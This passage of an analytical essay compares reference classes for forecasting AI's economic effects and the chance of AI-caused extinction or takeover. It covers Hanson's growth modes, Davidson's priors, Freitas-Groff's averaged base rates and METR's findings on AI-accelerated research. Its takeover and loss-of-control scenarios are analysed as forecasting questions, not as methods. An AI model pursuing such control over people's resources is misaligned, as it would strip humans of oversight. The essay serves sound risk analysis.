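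Their example of a good forecast supports only part of this. In 2021 Kokotajlo described what he expected AI to be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction, as he conceded. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of how AI will affect society, including forecasts of a slow and manageable transition.

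### What the record leaves out

Historians can find out how many factories used electric motors in a given year, and economists can estimate how much the motors added to output. Such figures are directly relevant to how soon AI might change the economy, but not to whether people can keep control of a system that acts on its own, because steam engines and dynamos never acted on their own.

People have never lost control of the world to a general-purpose technology, which gives a base rate of 0%. But that rate is drawn from technologies like the steam engine, which could not plan against their owners. Perhaps the closest case in computing is the worm that a student, Robert Morris, released in 1988, which copied itself from machine to machine much faster than he had intended. Engineers got rid of it within days. Pessimists expect advanced AI to be able to change its approach when people fight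 back, which the worm could not do.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is a causal framework for how technology and society affect each other. Their case for human control does not rest on frequencies. In the terms used earlier, the framework is an inside view, which the history of electricity illustrates. A critic can therefore reject the framework without disputing the history. oliviahelens, in the 2026 response *AI is Not Normal Technology*, would like their essay to be true but thinks it has significant flaws. The response argues that AI may differ so much from "normal" technology that progress on governing it and on giving it the right goals is urgent.

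In a 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that he expects people to be able to hand AI any task they can specify, while humans do the hard-to-define work in between. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people enough points at which to oversee the AI. He thinks the balance could break with "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with no people in the process, and he considers this a better target for regulation than superintelligence. An optimist who cites electricity as evidence of lasting control therefore has to argue that nobody will remove people from that process, or that doing so would be safe, and the history of electricity has no bearing on either claim.

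### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson also starts from economic history, but he divides it by growth rate rather than by invention. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over about two million years and found three modes of growth, each with a roughly constant doubling time.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
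|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 230,000 years | |
| Farming | about 860 years | about 270 times faster |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 57 times faster |

The simplest extrapolation is that the next jump will be as large as one of the last two. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by 270 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 57 gives about three months. Hanson's better-known forecast of one to two weeks comes from another way of fitting the same history. In the October 2000 version of his paper, he estimated that industry alone would double output every 6.3 years, and that the world was growing more slowly because the old farming economy still contributed part of the output. His doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting and 909 years for farming, so the two jumps are about 246-fold and 144-fold. Dividing 6.3 years by these gives 1.3 weeks and 2.3 weeks.

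Hanson dated the jump in a similar way. In each earlier mode, the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred before the next mode began. Eight doublings at 15 years each multiply output by 256 in 120 years. Since the industrial mode is more than a century old, he thought a successor might appear within the next century.

An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year and become about 67 million times larger. Shortages of energy or materials would presumably stop this growth long before then, so the forecast makes sense only as a description of a short burst.

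The result is also very sensitive to the details of the method. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected the next growth mode to double output in between one month and four years. Two years later, the slow end of his range was about two weeks, a hundredfold change, although no new jump had occurred. A reader of Overcoming Bias cited a paper in which Hanson modelled the economic effects of machine intelligence. That model gave growth of 45% a year and a doubling time of 18 months, at least 39 times longer than the one to two weeks he got from past jumps. The same reader complained that "within a century or so" is barely a prediction, since most people who hear it will be dead before anyone can check.

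There are only two jumps between the three modes, which is very little evidence about how large a third jump might be. The data are also poor. David Roodman, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, notes that Hanson relied mainly on figures from the economist Brad De Long. De Long had joined ordinary statistics of world output to a much older series of population estimates, so the growth rate of the hunting economy depends largely on guesses about how many people were alive.

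Growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it. But Holden Karnofsky observes in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, that growth could have accelerated continuously, in which case there were no separate growth modes and there is no next one to forecast. Growth has also been roughly constant since about 1900, according to Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Davidson still thinks growth could accelerate again. If AI could do most of the work that people do, more machines would produce more output, which would pay for more machines. He also thinks that even someone who trusts no theory of growth should give some probability to another acceleration, because growth has sped up before.

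Narayanan and Kapoor thus expect change over decades, while Hanson's method allows for an economy that doubles in weeks. Both appeal to the history of industry, and they differ over how to measure it rather than over what happened. Suppose the change from farming to industry took a century. That was slow for the people living through it, and slow compared with the spread of steam engines. But a century is about 12% of the 860 years in which a farming economy doubled, and the same share of the industrial economy's 15-year doubling time is 21 months. Whether the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for slow or fast change therefore depends on whether a forecaster measures it in years or as a share of the previous doubling time. History alone cannot settle which measure suits AI. Someone who thinks that people and institutions set the pace will choose years, while someone who thinks that machines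 will take over the work of adapting may prefer the share of doubling time.

### Laplace's rule and the date of advanced AI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, with as little theory as possible. He asked what probability someone should give to AGI if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it and roughly how hard such projects are.

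He began with Laplace's rule, the same formula that gave 91% or 67% for the extinction of large animals. After *n* trials without a success, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success on the next trial, and an *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials. If each calendar year is one trial and the first was 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, then 65 trials had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. The chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is then 16/82, or about 20%.

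Laplace's rule starts from even odds, which implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in 1956. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose a more sensible chance for the first trial. He also added a second setting, the number of "virtual successes". According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), this controls how quickly the forecaster changes the estimate as failures accumulate. With one virtual success and a first-trial chance of *f*, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 1/*f*), which is Laplace's rule when *f* is one half.

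The forecaster still has to decide what counts as a trial. Davidson considered calendar years, years of work by researchers, and the computing power used to develop AI. The table below shows how much the choice matters, using the invented assumption that total research effort since 1956 triples between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036. If we divide the effort through 2020 into 65 equal portions, the next 16 years contain 130 more.

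| Chance on the first trial | What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance reaches 50% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | A calendar year | 20% | 2086 |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | A portion of research effort | 66% | 2031 |
| 1 in 300 | A calendar year | 4% | 2384 |
| 1 in 300 | A portion of research effort | 26% | 2048 |

Counting effort instead of years brings the 50% date forward by more than half a century in the first pair of rows and by more than three centuries in the second. All four rows use the same history, with no successes so far. Whether to count years or effort depends on whether discoveries come from the passing of time or from work. deBoer and Alexander differed on the same question when deBoer counted calendar time and Alexander used measures of growth.

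Davidson's own central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible settings gave anything from 1% to 18%. He chose the chance of success on the first trial partly by looking at other ambitious goals, including technologies that a scientific field was trying to build and well-known mathematical conjectures, so his method also involves choosing reference classes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless, arguing that nobody can say what the "first trial" at building AGI was. The objection is fair if the model is meant to describe research, but less damaging if it only supplies a starting figure.

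A second limitation has become much more important since 2021. The model counts a year without AGI as a failure, whatever else happens in that year. If 2026 ends without AGI, a forecaster who uses calendar years and a first-trial chance of 1 in 300 should, under the model, cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. Yet since 2021, AI has gone from writing short passages of code to proving famous conjectures. Nearly everyone who watched this raised their estimates, and they were right to, because progress towards AGI is evidence that it is getting closer.

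*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models under human direction, compares current forecasting methods. It finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, with the markets and the computing models centred on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median year for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

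The 69-year gap between those two answers looks like a forecast of slow diffusion, since the second question asks about deployment as well as ability. Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of the main points on which forecasters differ. But they also report that wording alone can move answers by 10 to 15 years, and that there are no resolved AGI forecasts to check any method against. Forecasts based on different methods could all be moving in the same direction because AI is improving faster than expected, or because the forecasters read the same news.

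### Evidence from late 2026

Two publications from November 2026 seem to support opposite sides. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how data centre construction has affected the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Because most of the equipment was imported, the construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs of this "debatable and not large".

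The 0.3% is a poor measure of AI's usefulness because it includes spending on building data centres but not what the AI in them produces. In the Federal Reserve paper, which addresses productivity more directly, Carollo and colleagues find that more companies are using AI, but most use it lightly or not at all, and its effect on productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent improvement in US productivity to causes that predate generative AI.

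This fits the class of steam and electricity, in which heavy investment comes first and productivity gains follow later. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of the economy than in the railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

Small effects on GDP are much weaker evidence against Hanson's class. In his account, the economy keeps growing at the old rate until the new mode is large enough to show up in the total, and the first decades of steam would not have looked like a 57-fold acceleration either. Both classes lead us to expect modest figures in 2026, so such figures hardly favour either. Evidence against a jump would have to come from a period in which a jump was clearly due by Hanson's method, and "within a century" does not commit him to one soon.

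The other publication was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

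In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Because easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra put the necessary gain in labour at about ten times by now, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. If better models then speed up the researchers further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

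This is closer to the mechanism of a growth jump than anything in the GDP figures, because the output of the process is also one of its inputs. Some forecasters moved their forecasts earlier because of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that sometime in 2027 a company will do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, whose previous forecast was the earliest among them, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

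Cotra's calculation can also support the other side. If ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, something else is already holding research back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour raised to 0.55 times computing power raised to 0.45. Doubling both inputs therefore doubles progress, and labour accounts for only about half of the gain. Given his estimate of how much Anthropic increased its computing power, AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

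Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Other general-purpose technologies have therefore helped to produce themselves, so this feature does not by itself show that AI belongs in a different class. A loop strong enough to keep accelerating would be new. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent such acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot judge how hard METR looked.

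Narayanan (2026) gives a reason to expect the loop to weaken. AI now writes nearly all the code in many companies, but they release software only somewhat faster and still need programmers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. A year earlier, people had expected this level of automation to make software output explode and programmers obsolete. By default, he expects the same pattern in AI research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. At an 80% success rate, the forecast lengths are 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal use and 41 times the figure from Google's.

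METR's finding thus fits the early part of a growth jump better than Furman's does, and anyone who had ruled out a feedback loop should take METR's finding seriously. But it also fits a general-purpose technology that is improving unusually fast, because it concerns well-defined tasks inside one company, where a new model can go from invention to use most quickly. We will be able to tell which class fits better only if the acceleration either compounds and spreads to the rest of the economy or fades.

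Neither outcome would show whether people can control the systems involved. METR treated the two questions separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought Anthropic's models of July 2026 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

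## Whether combining several reference classes settles the matter

Past panics, displaced species and steam engines suggest very different rates of disaster, and there is no generally accepted rule for choosing among them. A forecaster could instead use several classes at once. In the 2023 interview that Conversable Economist quotes, Kahneman recommended looking at the statistics for more than one class to which the problem belongs, although he was guessing at what Bent Flyvbjerg, whom he called the expert, would advise. Kahneman said that if the statistics tend to agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking".

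Combining several reference classes is a sound check when the classes agree. They may agree for one of Kahneman's examples, a new film that belongs both with the director's earlier films and with others of its genre. The classes that people have proposed for AI give estimates that differ by factors of a thousand or more, so the forecaster has to go back to thinking about AI itself. The forecaster could still get a number by averaging the classes.

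### Freitas-Groff's exercise

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected dozens of figures from six reference classes and averaged them, which he believed nobody had done before for superhuman AI. He estimated the chance that such AI causes human extinction and the share of the resources now available to people that it would control. Control is not the same as existential catastrophe, since an AI could control much of the economy and run it for people's benefit.

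The first table gives his results for extinction within fifty years. The geometric average multiplies figures instead of adding them, so very small ones lower it much more than they would an arithmetic average.

| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that meet a more capable one | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
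| Products with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | 0–0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The second gives the share of human resources that AI would control after fifty years. Freitas-Groff included governments and corporations because they combine many minds and are in that sense already more intelligent than any person.

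| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's projected share of the economy | 34–69% | 30.5% | 56% |
| Governments and corporations | 5–50% | 20% | 29% |
| Major inventions (chance of transforming the world) | 1–18% | 14% | 9% |
| Species more capable than others | almost 0–50% | 6% | 0.01% |
| All classes, weighted | | 15.7% | 25.8% |

From these figures he put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and the chance that AI would control the resources humans now control between 5% and 60%. He expected total existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of control, to fall between the two ranges. He concluded that past cases give a basis for concern about AI, but that most reference classes do not support a chance of doom above 50%.

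He gives no calculation for the outer limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and some individual figures in his data lie far outside them. The 2070 date also fits his method only loosely, because his fifty years begin when superhuman AI appears and would end in 2070 only if it had appeared in about 2020.

Some of Freitas-Groff's figures contain errors. The average for AI's share of the economy is below the bottom of its range, which is impossible. The geometric average for existing AI systems is above the top of its range, apparently because he repeated the ten-year maximum in the fifty-year table. More seriously, the 25.8% for control is probably wrong, because a fifty-year figure should lie between his corresponding figures for the first ten years (0.8%) and the long run (3.3%).

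He called the work rough and asked readers not to treat it as the final word. Open Philanthropy gave it a second prize of $37,500 in a 2023 contest for essays that challenged its views on AI. In a comment under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI*, an organiser wrote that the winning entries together had not changed the judges' views "a ton".

### How judgement gets back in

The 67% at the top of the species row is the share of large-animal genera that died out shortly after humans arrived. Counting species instead of genera gives 50%. Freitas-Groff then widened the reference class from humans to clever species in general. He counted eight living species of great ape, including humans, and knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused, so he divided 50% by eight and got 6.25%. Dividing by 450, his count of primate species, gives 0.11%.

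All three figures are based on the same animal deaths. A forecaster who thinks AI will surpass people as people surpassed chimpanzees should use 50%. Someone who thinks AI will be one clever species among many may prefer 0.11%. Freitas-Groff cites Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled their fate. This is good reason to doubt that greater intelligence always brings control, but it doesn't show whether AI will be more like the chimpanzee or the human.

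For products, it is hard to decide what counts as the outcome. Within fifty years of production, 58.5% of car models had a recall, but Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that a defective component kills a given car owner at about 1 in 27 million. He had to decide whether an AI catastrophe is more like a recall or a death, and he gave some weight to both. He considered products one of the least informative classes.

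For existing AI systems, he used a database of incidents and extrapolated from the few deaths in it to estimate the yearly chance of an incident that kills everyone. The estimate depended on the curve he fitted. A normal distribution (a bell curve) gave zero, while a Pareto distribution, which allows for rare events far larger than any seen so far, gave up to about 1 in 10,000. Neither passed a statistical test of fit, and he warned readers against relying on either.

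He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to spread across the world, and on that timescale an AI would do almost nothing in fifty years. But he reasoned that if time is measured in computations instead of years, an AI could get through the equivalent of human history in that period. He gave the two timescales equal weight for control of resources, which cut the species average from 12% to 6%.

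Finally, he weighted the figures, equally by default but less when they largely repeated each other. Across the classes, he gave the most weight to species, then to known threats of extinction, and much less to the rest, which he considered less informative. He found that the more one relies on humans' effect on animals, the more one should worry about AI. This holds for extinction but not for control. For extinction, giving the species class half the weight would by itself contribute 3.3 of the 3.75 percentage points. For control, the species class has the lowest average of the four because he divided those figures among apes and other primates too.

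*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay about forecasting, says that if the choice of outside view is subjective, it begins to look like "inside-views all the way down". That goes a little too far, because some inputs, such as how many mammoths survived, are facts that don't depend on the forecaster's judgment. But the choices that most changed Freitas-Groff's figures were judgments about what AI will be like.

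### Counting inventions that did not kill everyone

No invention has caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero however one counts. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff started from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a curve over all possible extinction rates that is symmetrical around one half. It affects the estimate as much as one earlier trial with half an extinction would. After *s* extinctions in *n* trials, the estimated chance of extinction in the next trial is (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), which is 1/(2*n* + 2) when there have been no extinctions.

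Suppose history contains 80 inventions that might have seemed able to wipe out humanity, and that they fall into 7 categories, such as explosives or engineered diseases. Counting categories gives an estimate of 1/16, or 6.25%. Counting inventions gives 1/162, or about 0.6%. The first estimate is about ten times the second, though both use the same history. Laplace's rule, a similar method, would give 11% for categories and 1.2% for inventions.

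Freitas-Groff got 5.0% by counting categories and 0.6% by counting individual inventions. For a third estimate, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly regard as extinction risks, and used that share to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed equally threatening. This gave 6.3%.

The right count depends on which trials were independent. If the hydrogen bomb could cause extinction only in the ways the atomic bomb already could, its failure to do so adds little evidence, and counting categories of invention is better than counting each invention. If each new weapon brought a new danger, each should count as a separate trial. Counting the trials therefore requires knowing how the inventions work.

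The record is also too short to exclude high rates. If each of 7 categories had a 48% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have a 1% chance of surviving all of them. The same is true of 80 inventions with a 5.6% chance each. Freitas-Groff included such figures as upper bounds, without adjusting for the selection effect in survivors' records.

### Two ways to average

The ordinary weighted average is P = Σ *wᵢfᵢ*, where *fᵢ* is the base rate in class *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If one class has a rate of 30% and another has a rate of 0.1%, a forecaster who gives the first a weight of 5% gets 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 1.6%. Giving it a weight of 50% yields about 15%.

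To take a geometric average, the forecaster converts each probability to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), raises each odds value to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and converts the product back to a probability.

| Weight on the 30% class | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 15% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 24% | 11% |

The higher class dominates the arithmetic average. The average falls below 1% only if the 30% class gets less than about 3% of the weight, and lowering the other class's rate barely changes it. If that rate fell from 0.1% to one in a million, the equally weighted arithmetic average would stay at 15%, but the geometric average would drop from 2.0% to 0.07%. A single zero makes the geometric average zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest figure, which therefore has a large influence on the result.

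If exactly one class is the right guide to AI, and the weights are the probabilities that each class is the right one, the laws of probability require the arithmetic average. The geometric average is a popular way to combine several people's imperfect estimates of the same probability. A reference class is more like a hypothesis about what AI resembles than like a person's estimate, so the arithmetic average seems the better choice here. For extinction, it gives 3.75%, more than a hundred times the geometric average of 0.03%.

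Some optimists object to how easily a small weight produces a worrying total. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* disputes that past disasters imply at least a 1% or 5% chance of a far larger, unprecedented one. It argues that probabilities in large systems tend to approach 0 or 1. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. On this view, the weight on a reference class with a 30% base rate could be far below 5%.

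That is possible, and nobody should choose 5% merely because it sounds modest. But the coin calculation works because each toss is independent and all of them must come up heads. Whether an AI catastrophe also needs many separate things to go wrong depends on facts about AI. One reader of the essay asked why the disappearance of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived did not count as evidence, which is again a dispute about which reference class to use.

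Averaging also helps less when the figures share an error. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that combining AI forecasters improves accuracy only to the extent that they are skilled and make different mistakes. Three of Freitas-Groff's species figures, those for genera, species, and large and medium-sized mammals, all describe the spread of modern humans. If that episode is a poor guide to AI, all three are wrong. He reduces this problem within a class by giving overlapping figures less weight.

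### His reply to the charge of tennis

Freitas-Groff considered the objection that his method would end in reference class tennis and found it informative but not very damaging. He replied that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of rates suggests a reasonable range, and that one can see which classes a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

The first reply is true but does little to resolve the dispute, because optimists and pessimists disagree about which classes are plausible. The second depends on the collection being a fair sample of comparisons, but it is one person's list, and a critic could lower the average by adding more classes of harmless things or raise it by adding more extinctions.

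The last reply is a good one, because players of reference class tennis seldom state what they are assuming about the other side's class, and a shared table makes them do so. An optimist who puts extinction at 0.01% can see that this gives almost no weight to the figures on humans and large animals, and can be asked why. A pessimist who gives 50% has to explain why the undivided human record deserves nearly all the weight. They may still disagree afterwards, but they will be disagreeing about whether AI resembles a new species or a new product, and they can use evidence about AI to argue that question.

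### Safeguards, and attempts to test them

One safeguard is to settle on the reference class before looking up its rate. Otherwise, a forecaster can define the class in a way that assumes the conclusion. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter from a forecasting course, cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election after grouping him with candidates who attract the media but "could never be president".

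This safeguard comes rather late for AI, since everyone in the dispute knows roughly how mammoths and coffee houses turned out. It could still help with rates nobody has worked out, such as the share of all new technologies that did serious harm. Two opponents could agree on the definitions and let a third person do the counting.

In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest trial of this idea, using AI forecasting systems. Their system does a brief first search, commits to a method for calculating a starting probability, and only then gathers the data. They compared it with a version that searched first and chose a method afterwards. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, on which 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50% earns 0.25. Committing first scored 0.0802, compared with 0.0882 for searching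 first, and used about half as many web searches. The test had only 37 questions, so one badly misjudged question could account for the gap.

Fixing the method still left a choice of data. On questions about share prices, the system used the same type of formula 91.8% of the time, but it took its measure of volatility from different sources in different forecasts. Similarly, people who agree on a reference class can still disagree about which records to use.

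Evidence on using several classes is weaker. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts on four language models from 2024, using 100 questions. A prompt called "Multiple Reference Classes" improved the Brier score by 0.004, which chance could easily explain. A prompt to start with the historical frequency of similar events improved it by 0.011. That was also within the range of chance in the main analysis, though a simpler analysis found a significant gain. Today's models are much stronger, so these results may no longer hold. Developers have often asked for a single class instead. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting, includes a prompt asking for the best reference class and a base rate as specific as possible without losing confidence in the number, which is close to Reichenbach's rule.

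More careful averaging may also distract forecasters from a better idea. *Combining Forecasts* describes a teacher who used several reference classes to estimate whether an autobiography would stay in a top three, and moved from 34% to 36%. A colleague noticed that autobiographies often stay there for some time and that this one had been unusually popular, gave well over 50%, and was right. One success proves little, but the colleague's reasoning is the kind of further thinking that Kahneman had in mind.

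A second safeguard is to let opponents nominate classes, so that nobody can leave out the awkward ones. The European Environment Agency tried something similar when it asked industry for examples of false alarms, without success. But nomination rewards extreme choices if the classes are weighted equally. If a pessimist names a class with a rate of 90% and an optimist names one with a rate of one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is 45% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.01%, so whoever chooses the averaging method decides the result. Opponents would need to agree on the method first, and let someone else set the weights or reject poor nominations.

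Publishing the weights is easier. Freitas-Groff posted his spreadsheet and invited readers to change the weights. Explicit steps also let people find errors later. Cao and colleagues' system recorded how much each new piece of evidence moved a forecast, so they could check those adjustments against events. They found that the system overstated the importance of evidence much more often than it understated it.

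All these trials depended on questions with known answers. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A reader who rejects the division by eight can still change 6.25% back to 50% in the published spreadsheet and see how much the final estimate changes.

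## Whether each camp uses base rates only when convenient

A published spreadsheet lets readers see how each weight affects an estimate, but not why someone chose that weight. Optimists and pessimists each suspect the other side of working backwards from the answer it wants. If they are right, the fault is selective appeal, which means accepting a kind of base-rate argument when it supports one's conclusion and rejecting it when it doesn't, without a reason that applies equally to both cases.

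### What would show selective appeal

A critic who makes this charge needs two statements by the same person on comparable questions, one that relies on a reference class and another that rejects a class of the same kind. The critic also has to check whether any reason the person could give would justify both statements.

Yudkowsky accused Hanson of using a base rate only when convenient in the comments under *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, while they were discussing sending messages to aliens. Yudkowsky thought Hanson relied on the trend towards more peaceful contact when he argued that AIs would trade with people, and asked why he would extrapolate for AIs but not for aliens. The two cases are comparable because both involve meeting a powerful stranger. But AIs would develop inside the human economy, under its laws and contracts, and aliens would not. If that was Hanson's reason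 for treating them differently, it would justify both of his views.

The test works only on individuals, because if one optimist dismisses old panics and another promises an age of plenty, they may simply disagree with each other. Stephen Messer, who co-founded an AI company, overlooks this in *The death of humanity* (2026). He claims that "doomers" warned about jobs from roughly 2013 to 2023, then moved on to extinction when the jobs did not disappear, summarizing this as "Same people. Different story." But Yudkowsky was already arguing with Hanson about self-improving AI in 2008, so the fear of such AI did not begin as a substitute for failed forecasts about jobs. Some individuals may have switched as Messer describes, and a critic could show it by quoting each of them giving both warnings.

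### Optimists on past panics and unprecedented benefits

Marc Andreessen has said enough about both the dangers and the benefits of AI to test whether he uses base rates consistently. In a 2023 essay published by his investment firm, a16z, he groups the fear of AI with past moral panics. He also ridicules people who say "this time is different" about jobs, on the grounds that every major technology so far has led to more jobs at higher wages. Yet he calls AI quite possibly the most important and best thing civilisation has created, "certainly on par with electricity and microchips, and probably beyond those", and says it may cause the greatest economic boom of all time. A colleague at a16z has quoted him as saying that AI is "bigger than the wheel".

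Andreessen has a partial defence. Economic booms have happened many times, and a record boom would be a larger one, while human extinction would be the first event of its kind. It is therefore consistent to expect a record boom and doubt extinction. But if AI's benefits may exceed those of electricity, then electricity's harms don't set an upper limit on AI's. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, so by his own reasoning AI's could be the worst so far. That falls well short of extinction, but it is more serious than his talk of panic suggests.

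Andreessen's argument is weaker when he compares people who worry about AI to apocalypse cults. He quotes a definition of millenarianism as the belief in a coming transformation "after which all things will be changed", and adds his own description of the change: "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world". taw's class of failed beliefs in a new world, "be it good or evil", also covered both hopes and fears, and taw dismissed both. Andreessen's definition includes people who expect AI to bring utopia, but he uses it only against people who are afraid. He could answer that the definition also requires a dramatic event and a devoted following, and that his own hopes involve neither. But that answer would also exempt a pessimist who expects people to lose control gradually and who belongs to no movement.

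This is the closest the essay comes to using base rates selectively, but his main reply to the fear of extinction doesn't depend on it. He calls that fear a "category error" because AI is code that people own and control, and evolution has not given it a drive to fight for survival. He says it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. This is an inside-view argument, so past panics about technology make it neither stronger nor weaker.

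By 2026 Andreessen was using history more evenly. In *The real AI boom hasn't even started yet* (Andreessen, 2026), a January interview, he says US productivity has been growing at about a third of its 1870–1940 pace. If AI tripled the current rate, he argues, workers would change jobs about as often as they did between 1870 and 1930, when people saw opportunity everywhere. He thinks mass unemployment would require productivity growth of 10% to 50% a year, "orders of magnitude" above anything on record. He admits to a "utopian temptation" but expects change to be incremental, because licensing rules, unions and cartels hold it back. According to a16z's summary of an April interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he also told both utopians and doomers that they expect change to come too fast.

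The January interview is good evidence that Andreessen doesn't use history selectively, since he also uses the same historical record to temper a hope he shares. But the gap between past growth and the growth he associates with mass unemployment is smaller than he suggests. If productivity now grows by 1.5% a year, his ratio puts the earlier pace at 4.5%, which is about half the low end of his range for mass unemployment. He also expects good outcomes whether or not growth stays within the historical range. If it does, he expects workers to do well because they did well before. If growth is much faster, he expects prices to collapse, which would make everyone richer and welfare cheap to provide. He therefore relies on history to judge how fast change will come, but his confidence that the change will be good comes from economic theory.

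AI's own history provides another test, because excitement about AI has repeatedly given way to disappointment since the first paper on neural networks in 1943. Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* (2026), the podcast version of the April interview, has "This Time Is Different" in its subtitle, and its description presents Andreessen as arguing that AI is more than another hype cycle. According to an automatic summary, Video Highlight's *Marc Andreessen introspects on Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw*, he first warned that the phrase is dangerous for investors, then listed four breakthroughs: language models that work, better reasoning, AI agents and self-improvement.

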